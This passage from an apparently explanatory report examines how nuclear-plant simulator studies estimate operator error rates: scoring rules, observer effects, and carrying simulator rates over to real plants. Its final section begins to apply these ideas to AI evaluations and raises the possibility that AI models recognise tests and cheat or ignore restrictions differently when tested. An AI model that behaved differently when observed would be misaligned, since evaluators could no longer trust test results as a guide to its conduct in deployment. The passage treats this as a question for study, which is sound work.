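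Crews did less well when they had to use discretion. One caution allowed them to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most did not recognise that the choice was theirs, and the majority let conditions worsen until they met a more explicit criterion.

In each event at least one crew, or roughly 10 per cent, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and taking the right action. This is far below the failure rates in the masked scenarios at Halden, but Roth and colleagues described difficulties in diagnosis and response rather than counting missed deadlines. The figure shows that crews can often handle an accident that their procedures do not fully cover. Roth and colleagues argue that the same kinds of situation are likely to arise in other emergencies. However, they chose these events for their difficulty, so the study does not show how often real crews have to go beyond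 their procedures.

### Three Mile Island and Palo Verde

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open after a loss of feedwater. The valve was on the pressuriser, the tank that controls reactor coolant pressure, and a control-room light made it appear closed. Coolant escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators took the high level to mean that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency injection, and part of the core melted.

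Later that year, the President's Commission on the accident reported that simulator training had not prepared the operators for accidents with several failures. Their training had stressed that they must not let the pressuriser fill completely, and following this rule did harm in the accident. The training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling reactor pressure, so no number of runs on it could have shown how crews would respond to this combination.

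The Halden study later included a similar problem. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a summary of the Halden and US studies, describes a relief valve that stayed partly open during the masked tube rupture. Half the crews saw an indicator that correctly read "open", and all of them ordered the backup valve closed within five minutes. The other half saw "closed", and the paper lists their task among the most difficult in the tube rupture scenarios. A misleading indicator can thus cause crews to fail even when the fault has been well known for decades.

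On 14 March 1993, a steam generator tube ruptured at Palo Verde in Arizona. Tube ruptures are a standard training scenario, but with the radiation readings the crew had, the plant's diagnostic chart did not lead them to the tube rupture procedure. They used a more general recovery procedure instead and took nearly three hours to isolate the generator. The NRC later warned other plants about weaknesses in emergency procedures that the event had exposed.

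A faulty chart would also delay a well-trained crew, so the delay alone does not show a gap in this crew's training. The event does resemble the masked rupture at Halden, because in both cases the crew faced a familiar type of accident without the sign that normally leads to its procedure. Crews that have practised tube ruptures can therefore still find a particular one unfamiliar.

### How difficult a scenario should be

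The Halden investigators deliberately chose adverse conditions. Bye and colleagues note that most HRA methods would estimate a failure probability of around one in 1,000 for the simple tasks, and at that rate 14 crews would seldom produce a failure. Harder scenarios reveal more about how crews fail, but the resulting failure rate applies only to those scenarios. The summary of the two studies describes some of the complex scenarios as plausible but rare, with far more difficulties than standard risk models include.

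An analyst who wants one error rate for all tube ruptures must weight each version by how often it occurs:

HEP = (1 − w) × HEP(plain) + w × HEP(masked)

Here w is the share of ruptures that are masked, and its values in the table are invented. The table uses Halden's rate of 0.5 for the masked version. For the plain version, one column uses Halden's rate of 1 in 14 and the other uses the typical prediction of 1 in 1,000.

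| Share of ruptures that are masked | Overall HEP if the plain rate is 0.071 | Overall HEP if the plain rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.071 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.076 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

If one rupture in 100 is masked, using the masked rate for all ruptures overstates the HEP by a factor of about seven in the middle column and more than 80 in the last. Ignoring masked ruptures barely changes the HEP in the middle column but makes it too low by a factor of six in the last. The overall rate depends more on the rare, difficult versions of an accident when crews are better at the ordinary one. The simulator can provide the failure rate for each version, but the analyst has to use other evidence to estimate how often each version occurs.

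### Limits on unfamiliar scenarios

Designers can make a known accident less familiar by combining it with another fault, removing an expected sign or changing the timing. Roth and colleagues tested their basic scenarios with training instructors, then adapted them with the instructors at each plant. Bye and colleagues stress that a combination of failures must remain plausible to the operators. Otherwise, crews may treat the session as a puzzle and stop behaving as they would at work.

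The Halden crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The investigators varied the scenario order and avoided running two of the same type in succession on one day. Each crew still faced both tube ruptures during a three-day visit, so the first could have prepared it for the second. Varying the order spreads this effect across the two versions but does not remove it. The tests also lasted seven weeks, with two crews a week from the same plant, so later crews could have heard what to expect.

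Once a crew has discussed an unfamiliar scenario with an instructor, it becomes part of the crew's training, as happened with the open valve at the US plant. Investigators therefore need to record what each crew has practised and how recently, or they may mistake the effect of a recent exercise for general skill.

Designers are also limited to faults that somebody has thought of and that the simulator can reproduce. Better sharing of experience helps to ease this limit. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. The event did little damage, and its lessons did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, where the same things later happened.

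If nobody has imagined an accident, the risk model contains no human failure event for it, so correcting the existing HEPs cannot account for it. Simulator exercises can still test general skills, such as distinguishing the effects of the crew's own actions from those of a fault, but the crew knows that somebody designed the problem and can reasonably assume that it has a solution.

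## How instructors score crews and what counts as an error

A simulator run produces an error rate only after someone decides which of the crew's actions were errors. An instructor decides in routine training, an examiner in a licensing examination, and a researcher in an experiment. They apply different standards, so one may record a failure where another would record a success.

### From an action to a recorded error

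If an emergency diesel generator loses its cooling water during a training session, the crew has to notice and stop the generator before it overheats. In the NRC's SACADA scheme, stopping the generator is a "training objective element", one of the things a crew should do about a particular fault.

According to *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018), the plant's instructors write the scenario and usually try it out themselves. They enter the conditions for each element, such as the workload and the time available, before any crew faces the scenario, and enter the result after the run. *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) lists four ratings: excellent, satisfactory, satisfactory with deficiencies, and unsatisfactory. For the lower two, the record also covers the type of error, its cause, whether anyone corrected it and how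 it affected the scenario. Each crew's performance of one element is one data point.

The standard for the diesel generator is clear because the crew must stop it before it stops automatically. Other elements require more judgment from the instructor. The NRC's notes on its public SACADA data include one element that requires the crew to lower a steam pressure setting within 45 minutes, and another that reads only "Make appropriate notification".

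The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's system, HuREX, also uses regular training sessions, but analysts identify the errors from recordings. They check the written instructions against video, control and plant logs, and the crew's path through the procedures. According to *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data* (Kim, 2020), they count an error only if the operator departed from the procedure and this led to a bad result, such as operating equipment wrongly or moving to the wrong procedure. They count every other task as a success.

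This rule keeps harmless slips out of the error rate, but it makes the rate depend on how often slips matter. Suppose operators skip 1 check in 10, and 1 check in 20 would have revealed a fault. Operators would then miss a fault in only 1 check in 200, so the recorded error rate would be 0.005. A risk analyst estimating how often operators miss an existing fault needs the rate of skipped checks, which is 0.1.

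### What logs, instructors and crews can miss

A computer log records the time of every switch movement but cannot show whether an operator checked a display. Krois and Haas report that the Oak Ridge investigators scored some monitoring tasks by the result instead, counting an error whenever the crew let the plant exceed a system limit, whether or not anyone had looked at the gauge. This method detects inattention only when the plant goes on to exceed a limit.

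Understanding is just as hard to observe. Chang and colleagues say that entering the correct procedure generally represents understanding the problem, so a crew that guessed the right procedure would look the same as one that had worked out the cause.

For each task in the later Oak Ridge experiments, the investigators recorded whether the operator began it, how many parts they did correctly, how many limits they respected, whether they met the success criteria and how long they took. In the pressurised-water experiment, the investigators also used six measures of the state of the plant, such as how long the reactor coolant was within 40 degrees of boiling. A crew could therefore score well on procedure and badly on plant control, or the reverse.

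An instructor can judge things that are hard to extract from a log, such as whether the crew discussed the right problem or divided the work sensibly. But the instructor has to follow several people at once, and already knowing what is wrong with the plant can make a reasonable hesitation look like a mistake. At Oak Ridge, operators from the same training group who were not taking part in the run filled in checklists of who did what and when. The investigators later used these checklists and the video to complete a new one.

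The crew's own account can reveal what the operators were thinking, which a log would not show. In one SACADA example, an operator failed to stop all the pumps drawing water from a storage tank when its level fell too low. The operator had believed that the level would stop falling once some of the pumps switched to another source.

These accounts depend on memory and candour. In another SACADA example, a crew responding to a tube rupture had to stop the emergency injection and then keep the reactor coolant pressure steady. The instructor rated the crew's performance unsatisfactory, and the record lists poor coordination and "personal attitude" as the reasons. The crew did not comment, so the record doesn't show which part of the task went wrong.

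Causes are also harder to establish than failures. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes how the Halden investigators used video to write "crew stories" showing where each crew got into difficulty. They expected to identify causes easily but often found several contributing to the same failure. For example, a poor procedure might contribute to a failure that better training would have prevented. Researchers with recordings found this difficult, so the cause an instructor enters after a busy training session is probably less reliable than the record that the crew failed.

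### The same ten runs under different rules

In a hypothetical example, ten crews face a steam generator tube rupture and have to isolate the ruptured generator. The training standard requires them to carry out every step correctly and finish within 20 minutes. A research study scores them only on the 20-minute limit. The risk model allows 30 minutes, after which the generator would overfill.

| Crew | What happens | Training standard | 20-minute limit | 30-minute limit |
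|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Isolate the generator without a mistake within 18 minutes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | Skips a valve check, without ill effect, and isolates the generator at 17 minutes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | Closes a valve on the wrong generator, corrects this and isolates the right one at 19 minutes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 9 | Makes no mistakes but takes 24 minutes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
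| 10 | Overlooks the rising water level and takes 35 minutes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Error rate** | | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

The training standard gives an error rate four times as high as the risk model's. Under HuREX's rule, only crews 8 and 10 made errors, because only their departures from procedure had consequences. HuREX also calculates the rate per instruction rather than per run. Kim's first project obtained 10,768 data points from 223 runs, or about 48 per run. If each of the ten runs here had 50 instructions, two errors would give a rate of 2 in 500, or 0.004.

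Chang and colleagues point out that an error in HRA typically means that the plant lost a function, whereas an unsatisfactory rating from an instructor can mean less than that. In two of the four real unsatisfactory performances they describe, the error did not affect control of the plant, though someone corrected it late. One crew was slow to change procedures after the reactor core became too hot, and the other did not check that certain electrical breakers had closed. An instructor has good reason to mark both down, since the next crew may not recover in time.

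Researchers may also choose a strict definition for practical reasons. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, explain that some of the study's success criteria were stricter than those in many standard risk models so that investigators could clearly observe whether a crew had met them. This is one reason to interpret the study's high failure rates carefully, since even the crews that failed the masked tube rupture eventually isolated the generator.

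A strict count does not necessarily give a cautious estimate for the plant. If e is the proportion of runs with a lapse and r is the proportion of those lapses that the crew makes good in time, then

HEP = e(1 − r)

In the example, the lapse rate e is 0.4 and the recovery rate r is 0.75, so the HEP under the risk model's limit is e(1 − r) = 0.1. If plant crews lapsed as often but recovered from only half of their lapses, the HEP would double to 0.2, while the error rate under the training standard would stay at 0.4. An analyst therefore needs to know how often plant crews recover as well as how often they lapse.

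Real operators might recover from errors more often than a simulator record suggests. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues note in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* that examinations typically last an hour or two, and that operators in a real accident may have longer to correct a mistake than an examiner would allow. But simulator crews may find mistakes sooner because they expect trouble.

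The choice of rating can also change which kinds of task seem most error-prone. The percentages in this table come from SACADA counts in *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities* (Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago, 2018).

| Kind of task | Data points | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory or with deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring | 2,771 | 0.58% | 1.37% |
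| Diagnosing and planning | 5,485 | 0.71% | 1.99% |
| Operating controls | 3,463 | 1.36% | 2.37% |
| Communicating outside the control room | 1,072 | 1.40% | 2.05% |
| All, including 12,993 unclassified | 25,784 | 0.73% | 1.72% |

Counting performances rated as having deficiencies, as well as those rated unsatisfactory, more than doubles the overall error rate. Crews appear to do almost twice as badly at operating controls as at diagnosis if only unsatisfactory ratings count, but only about 20 per cent worse if both do. Instructors may be more willing to fail a crew for using the wrong switch than for muddled reasoning that led to a good outcome.

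Detection has the lowest error rate in both columns. Crews may really be better at it, but a missed check is also the easiest kind of error for an instructor to overlook.

### How far the scores agree

Oak Ridge compared experts' ratings of crews with the objective task measures in its experiment with 20 pressurised-water crews. Krois and Haas report only "some limited correspondence" between the two.

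This could mean that one of the methods was poor, but Krois and Haas suggest another possibility. Operators have to meet a high standard to get a licence, so licensed operators may all perform near the top of the range, with differences so small that they are hard to measure. Suppose skill varies among crews with a standard deviation of 1, and each of two scoring methods adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between their scores is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the standard deviation of skill is only 0.25 and the scoring errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.2.

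Expert ratings and counts of correct steps may also measure different things. According to Krois and Haas, experts combine their observations and compare them with their own idea of how operators should respond. An expert might rate a crew highly for recognising the main danger even if it missed several minor steps, while a count of correct steps would favour a more methodical crew. Limited agreement between the two scores does not show which would better predict performance in a real accident.

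Two experts might score the same crew differently. Gore and colleagues report pilot studies in which examiners gave similar ratings after minimal training, but the examiners were rating the severity of the conditions operators faced, not whether an operator had passed or failed. Chang and Franklin describe a two-day course meant to make SACADA entries consistent between plants and between instructors, but give no figures for agreement.

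Even a high figure could be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose that crews fail one per cent of tasks, and that an instructor recognises 80 per cent of these failures but also wrongly fails one per cent of good performances. The recorded error rate is then

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.018

This recorded failure rate is nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the recorded failures are successes that the instructor misjudged. If a second instructor is equally accurate and judges independently, the two will agree on almost 98 per cent of all tasks, because nearly all tasks are successes. But the second will confirm only about 36 per cent of the failures the first recorded. A useful test of agreement would therefore report agreement on failures separately.

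### How being scored changes what crews do

Crews that know an instructor is scoring them may act as the observer would want, a tendency called policy response bias. Psychologists call the features of a study that encourage this "demand characteristics". Shirley and Smidts give the example of an operator who might skip procedural steps at the plant but follows every step when an NRC evaluator is watching.

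How the simulator affects the error rate depends on what counts as an error. If the analyst counts skipped steps, simulator data will make plant crews look more careful than they are. If the analyst counts missed deadlines, the simulator error rate may be too high, because following every step may slow crews down. In Halden's plain tube rupture scenario, for instance, the only crew that missed the deadline was a thorough one.

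Kim reports that operators in training tended to be "somewhat negligent" in minor tasks that did not directly affect plant safety. They may concentrate on what they expect the instructor to judge. HuREX collects data on many such minor tasks, so its error rates for them could be too high even if crews are unusually careful with important tasks.

Shirley and Smidts did not measure policy response bias in their student experiment. They assumed that it stayed constant, and thought students were less likely than professional operators to worry about an evaluator. They suggest making studies truly anonymous, but training is meant to find and correct particular crews' weaknesses, which is hard to do anonymously. SACADA's software can automatically email plant managers when a crew's performance meets set criteria. This helps managers act quickly, but it gives operators a reason to look good, and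 instructors may hesitate to enter a rating that will trigger an email.

Instructors can also influence the performance they are scoring. In the licensing examination described earlier, the instructor answers the crew's questions as both the field operator and the shift manager. An instructor who replies at once to most questions but pauses over one about the ruptured generator may tell the crew where to look. Asking "Are you sure?" would be a stronger hint. If the crew then corrects its mistake, the record may show a recovery that would not have happened at the plant. Scripted answers reduce this risk but cannot cover every question. How often such cues change the result is unknown.

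### Examinations, training and research

Gore and colleagues collected results from licensed operators' periodic requalification examinations held between February 1991 and December 1992. Examiners had chosen the critical tasks in advance and judged each operator individually. Operators failed 45 of 4,071 tasks, or 1.1 per cent. That failure rate is close to SACADA's overall unsatisfactory rate of 0.73 per cent, and far below the 50 per cent of crews that missed the deadline in Halden's masked tube rupture.

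These rates do not show how the type of session affects performance, because the tasks and the definitions of failure differ too much. The examination figure covers individuals doing tasks important to safety and leaves out help from other crew members. The training figure covers a broader mix of tasks, including notifications that risk models usually ignore. Research scenarios are often deliberately difficult, as at Halden.

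The examiner must also pass or fail the operator on each task, whereas a SACADA instructor can record a satisfactory performance with deficiencies. Krois and Haas note that the NRC's main concern in licensing is to separate safe from unsafe performance rather than good from superior. Gore and colleagues also had an incomplete sample, with reports for 52 per cent of the scheduled examinations. Coverage ranged from 28 per cent in one NRC region to 97 per cent in another.

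Two sets of SACADA data allow a rough comparison with less difference in scoring. Chang and colleagues found 89 unsatisfactory performances among 7,042 data points (1.3 per cent) in a mixture of plant training and experiments. In Nelson and colleagues' later training data, performance was unsatisfactory on 117 of 12,791 classified tasks (0.9 per cent). Harder experimental scenarios could explain the higher rate in the mixed data, but so could changes in the training scenarios or in the instructors' standards. Isolating the effect of the type of session would require comparable crews to do the same tasks in an examination, in routine training and in an experiment, with the same people scoring all three.

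There are strong practical reasons to rely on routine training. Operators normally attend five or six training cycles a year, so plants can keep collecting data for as long as they operate. Chang and Franklin contrast this with research projects, which typically last a few years and collect far less data. For the NRC's earlier database, HERA, specialists reconstructed real events at about one a month, and it held about 20 events when the work stopped in 2011.

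Training is also a familiar part of an operator's job, usually with the plant's own instructors and no visiting research team, which should reduce the effects of taking part in a special study. The NRC considered using licensing examinations as well, but it could not change what examiners recorded, and security rules would have delayed access to the results.

However, crews know that instructors are assessing them even in familiar training, and a larger database cannot remove a bias that affects every session. The database will average out differences between strict and lenient instructors only if it includes enough of both. The plants that contribute may also be unusual. The NRC expected utilities to be reluctant to share training results, and SACADA began with a plant whose manager had offered to collaborate. By 2018 only a few plants had used the system.

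Researchers running experiments can record more detail than instructors, who have little time between sessions. Experiments are therefore better for learning why crews fail, while training data are better for estimating how often crews receive a poor rating. Chang and Franklin say that analysts must adjust rates estimated from training data for differences between training and real events in success criteria, crew composition and stress.

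## How analysts carry simulator rates over to the plant

Suppose crews in a simulator fail a task ten times in 1,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.01. An analyst can derive a human error probability (HEP) for the plant from this rate in several ways. The table shows the result of each, using invented figures for everything except the simulator rate.

| What the analyst does | Result | What has to be true |
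|---|---|---|
| Uses the rate unchanged | 0.01 | The simulator has absolute validity for this task |
| Multiplies it by a performance shaping factor, here 5 for stress | 0.05 | The simulator rate is right for a calm crew, and the factor is right for a stressed one |
| Treats it as evidence in a Bayesian update, here with a prior estimate of 0.03 worth 100 opportunities | 0.012 | A simulator run says as much about the plant as a real event does |
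| Keeps the rate but widens its uncertainty, here by a factor of about four each way | 0.0025 to 0.04 | The bias is no larger than the range allows |
| Uses only the ratio between two conditions | No HEP without a base rate from elsewhere | The simulator has relative validity |

Performance shaping factors, such as the stress multipliers in THERP, adjust error rates for accident conditions, not for the use of a simulator. Simulator crews are already under some stress, so an analyst who multiplies their error rate by a stress factor may count part of that stress twice. Multiplication can also give a probability above 1, since five times a human error probability of 0.3 is 1.5. Multiplying the odds of failure, p ÷ (1 − p), by five instead keeps the probability below 1, at 0.68.

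In a Bayesian update, the analyst gives the prior estimate a weight, expressed as a number of opportunities. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, give this formula:

updated HEP = (prior HEP × prior weight + failures) ÷ (prior weight + opportunities)

In the table's example, the estimate is (3 + 10) ÷ 1,100, or 0.012, because the 1,000 simulator runs almost completely override the prior. An analyst who thinks ten simulator runs are worth one real event could count the 1,000 runs as one failure in 100 opportunities, which gives 0.02. This moves the estimate towards the prior, which improves it only if the prior is closer to the true rate than the simulator rate is.

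Widening the uncertainty can also raise the HEP, because analysts usually put the mean of the distribution into the risk model. Suppose the odds of failure in the plant are equally likely to be above or below the simulator's, and have a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of four of them. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean HEP is about 0.014, 40 per cent higher than the simulator rate of 0.01.

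Analysts can use the ratio between two simulator error rates even if the rates themselves differ from the plant's, as long as the ratio is the same. In the HuREX data, Kim and colleagues report an error rate of 0.00043 for gathering information, and a rate about 4.5 times higher when the crew also had an urgent additional task. An analyst could apply that ratio to a base rate from another source. But suppose plant crews without an urgent task are less alert than simulator crews and make three times as many errors, while crews with an urgent task make the same number in both settings. The ratio in the plant would then be about 1.5.

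### A bias that more runs cannot remove

The following illustration separates sampling error from simulator bias. Ten failures in 1,000 opportunities give a simulator HEP of about 0.01, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.006 to 0.016. Let k be the odds of failure in the plant divided by the odds in the simulator. If the simulator HEP is p, then

plant HEP = kp ÷ (1 − p + kp)

Analysts can estimate the odds of an error in the plant by multiplying the odds in the simulator by a factor k. If k is 1, the human error probability (HEP) is the same in both settings. The factor would be below 1 if simulator crews were careless, and above 1 if they did better than plant crews because they expected trouble. If the simulator HEP is 0.01 and k may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 8, the plant HEP lies between about 0.005 and 0.075.

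| Failures in the simulator | 90% interval for the simulator HEP | Range for the plant HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.006 to 0.016 | 0.003 to 0.12 |
| 1,000 in 100,000 | 0.0095 to 0.0105 | 0.005 to 0.08 |
| Unlimited runs at a rate of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.075 |

(The last column combines the ends of the sampling interval with the lowest and highest values of k.)

Running the simulator a hundred times as often almost eliminates the sampling error, but the plant HEP remains uncertain by a factor of about 15. Real events are much more informative about k. The chance of seeing no failures in 50 real events would be 2 per cent if k were 8 and about 60 per cent if k were 1. Fifty successes in the plant would therefore be good evidence against a large bias, which no number of simulator runs could provide. Plants may accumulate 50 comparable events for a common fault, but not for a tube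 rupture.

### One action estimated from two databases

If a plant loses all feedwater, its steam generators can no longer remove heat from the reactor. As a last resort, the crew can inject cold water into the reactor coolant system and let hot coolant out through relief valves. Operators call this "feed and bleed". Kim and colleagues report human error probabilities (HEPs) for this action from SACADA and HuREX, keeping the two sets of data separate.

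With SACADA, the analyst breaks the action into tasks and finds the failure rate for each from training records made under similar conditions. If the rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

HEP = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Three groups of analysts applied simulator-derived error rates to a plant with conventional control panels, using a database of about 18,000 data points. The HuREX analysis was for a Korean plant with a fully digital control room.

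| Database | How the analysts used it | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| SACADA | 11 tasks, with a statistical test for similar conditions | 0.039 |
| SACADA | 3 tasks, using only records with identical conditions | 0.061 |
| SACADA | 3 tasks, with expert judgment of which conditions were similar | 0.019 |
| HuREX | 20 small tasks taken from the written procedures | 0.039 |

The four results differ by a factor of 3.2 at most, but two analyses of the same database differ by a factor of about 16 on one step, and also on which step is hardest. In the analysis with identical conditions, crews mostly fail at deciding what to do, with an HEP of 0.053 for that task. The analysis based on expert judgment used more records and had only four failures in 1,169 for the same task, or 0.0034. Its highest failure rate was for monitoring, with two failures in 155.

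The match between HuREX and one of the SACADA results is also partly a coincidence. The analysts halved the HuREX total of 0.078 because a later step in the procedure gives the crew a chance to catch its mistakes. They had no data on that kind of recovery, so they took the factor of 0.5 from a general HRA rule. The actions also differed, since the Korean plant needed someone outside the control room to supply power to the valves.

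Neither calculation corrects for the simulator setting, so k is in effect 1 in all four estimates. Kim and colleagues do tell analysts to allow for differences between the environment that supplied the data and the one in the risk model, such as differences in procedures and control-room equipment. They also suggest extra multipliers for exceptional circumstances, and warn against using the numbers for other purposes without further analysis. The uncertainties they name in simulator data come from variation among tasks, operators and scenarios, all of which can be studied in the simulator.

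### How the NRC generalises simulator data

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method draws on a much broader mix of evidence. In the draft report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collect data from nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. They sort the data into 27 tables according to what affected performance.

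Three tables give base HEPs for unfamiliar scenarios, missing or unreliable information, and complex tasks. Another 17 give weights for conditions such as noise, fatigue, poor procedures and stress. The rest cover subjects such as the lowest HEPs people achieve, the time tasks take and recovery from errors. The NRC staff derive values for IDHEAS-ECA from these data by assessing the data points, separating the effects of conditions that occurred together and estimating the lowest HEPs. They then check that the results are reasonable and calibrate them.

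Using data from laboratory tasks and other industries as well as simulators makes the method less dependent on any one simulator, and a bias shared by all training simulators would distort only part of the evidence. But those other sources may differ from control-room work even more than a simulator exercise does. None of the 20 factors with base human error probabilities or weights represents the simulator setting. An analyst who thinks simulator crews are too alert would have to account for this indirectly, for example by treating the real event as less familiar or more stressful.

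Xing and colleagues also tabulate how long crews took to isolate a ruptured steam generator in actual and simulated events. An analyst would need such comparisons to estimate a correction.

### From a simple simulator to a full-scope one

Comparing a simple simulator with a full-scope one is much easier than comparing a simulator with a plant. If error rates do not transfer even between simulators, there is less reason to expect them to transfer to a plant. Successful transfer between simulators would be weaker evidence about the plant, because operators in both simulators know that nothing real is at stake.

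Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) collected errors from 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each run had one participant and used either Rancor, which simulates a highly simplified plant, or the more complicated Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS). *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) compares the results with HuREX data from licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of errors and opportunities.

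| Task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | CNS, students | CNS, operators | Full-scope, operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a simple control, such as closing a valve | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Setting a control to a given value | 4.1% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Adjusting a control continuously as the plant responds | 50% | 35% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| All recorded tasks | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

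(The full-scope figure for all tasks includes some data from analogue control rooms.)

When all tasks are pooled, Rancor seems to give almost exactly the right error rate for licensed operators, because its rates are too low for some tasks and too high for others. To convert the operators' Rancor error rates to full-scope simulator rates, an analyst would have to multiply by about nine for simple controls, by 1.5 for setting a value and by 0.15 for continuous adjustment. No single correction factor would work, as with the Oak Ridge response times.

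The three tasks come in the same order of difficulty in Rancor as in the full-scope simulator. This order did not clearly hold in the CNS, even though the CNS is the more realistic of the two simple simulators. Operators made only nine errors on these tasks in the CNS, so chance could easily have changed the order.

Working alone may account for some of the differences, because a lone participant has no colleague to notice a mistake. Licensed operators on the CNS failed to correct 11 of their 12 errors in gathering information, while crews in digital full-scope simulators failed to correct 12 of 27. The scenarios and equipment also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a crew.

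### Students in place of operators

On Rancor, students' and licensed operators' error rates on the three control tasks differed by a factor of at most 1.4. Error rates depended more on the simulator than on who was using it. But students were a poor substitute for operators when the task required interpreting the situation. On the CNS, students made nine errors in 30 attempts to identify the overall state of the plant, while operators made none in 30.

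Even the direction of an effect may not carry over. Park and colleagues report that students' HEPs on Rancor were about four times higher for tasks with automatic controls than for tasks with manual ones. Many students did not keep watching the core temperature while the automatic system raised the reactor's power. For operators, the ratio was 1.7, which was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether automation affected them.

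The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility has also used students, because operators are expensive and hard to recruit. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes training students to act as reactor operators on a digital copy of a control room. The students checked instruments, watched for changes (which the investigators call detection) and operated controls. Detection always produced the highest workload, whichever display the students used.

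Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared 71 students with 18 former operators on the same type of simulator. They found no significant difference in workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, though some ratings on another questionnaire differed. To produce this result, they had removed 43 per cent of the controls from the students' panels and given the rest simpler names. The similar scores suggest that the simplification worked, but students could still make many more errors than operators on a full panel.

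Workload is also a poor guide to error rates. Detection was the most demanding task in the test facility, but detection and monitoring tasks had the lowest error rate in the SACADA counts described earlier.

### Touchscreens and hard panels

Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, tested 48 former operators in a simulated loss of all AC power. Eighteen used a touchscreen simulator that covered part of the plant's work, and 30 used a full-scope simulator with conventional hard panels. Electrical activity in the brain varied across the three kinds of task in a similar way on both simulators, but it changed more from the resting level on the full-scope one.

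The ranking for communication also changed. Operators completed the smallest share of communications correctly during detection on the touchscreen simulator and during checking on the full-scope simulator. Hughes and colleagues conclude that results from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to analogue ones. The two simulators represented different plants and used somewhat different procedures. The investigators also had difficulty recording performance on the analogue simulator, so they could not compare how often operators got the tasks themselves wrong.

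Touchscreens have since become a practical concern, because restarting plants may need to train and examine operators before they have a full replica of the control room. In *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 5*, Dickerson and Hughes Green (2025) reanalysed the facility's earlier data. Students chose the correct control less often on a touchscreen than with a mouse and keyboard when detecting changes or operating controls. They also needed more attempts when the control was on a lower screen. Dickerson and Hughes Green accept students as stand-ins for operators only in tasks that rely on skills or rules.

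*Human Performance Test Facility Volume 7* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. Six NRC instructors worked through the same two scenarios, one of them a tube rupture, on hard panels and then on touchscreens running the same plant software. They rated the hard panels at 77 out of 100 for usability and the touchscreens at 41. They knew the hard panels better, but they always used them first, so practice with the scenarios should have made the touchscreen runs easier.

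In one touchscreen run, a virtual button stayed pressed after the operator had let go. The water level in a steam generator kept changing, nobody noticed immediately, and the simulated plant tripped. An analyst working only from the log could easily record this as an operator error, although a hard-panel control room has no such button. Glare also made it hard for the examiner to see which control an operator had touched when the room lights were off. Both faults would make the simulator error rate wrong even if the operators' skill and alertness stayed the same.

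### Whether to use the rates as absolute values

The strongest argument for using simulator rates is that the alternatives are weaker. Xing and colleagues say that many older HRA methods lacked a strong basis in data, and the resulting uncertainties were sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. The usual substitute is expert judgment, but experts may have formed their views by watching crews in simulators. Licensed crews following their own plant's procedures in a simulator approximate plant operation better than most other sources of data.

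The opposing view is that nobody should treat an uncalibrated rate as an absolute value. A rate from thousands of opportunities has a narrow sampling interval, which readers can mistake for the whole uncertainty. The uncertainty in an expert's guess is easier to recognize. The SHEEP results also show that a rate for a single task can transfer badly even when the average is right, which matters because a risk model uses rates for particular tasks.

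Which view should prevail depends on how close the estimated risk is to the regulator's limit. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the simulator HEP is 0.01 and the plant HEP lies between 0.005 and 0.075. If the accident begins once in 1,000 years and the crew's failure leads to core damage, core damage occurs 5 to 75 times per million years. A regulator with a limit of 100 per million years can accept the plant without knowing k. If the limit is 20, the plant passes on the unadjusted simulator rate, which gives 10 per million years, but it should fail if k is above about two.

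## Whether AI models recognise tests and behave differently in them

AI developers also have to use rates measured in tests to judge how a model will behave in deployment, when real users rely on it. In an evaluation, investigators give the model a constructed task or scenario and score what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a program. Others measure propensity, such as whether it will cheat or ignore a restriction when it has the chance. A propensity score is the counterpart of a human error probability.

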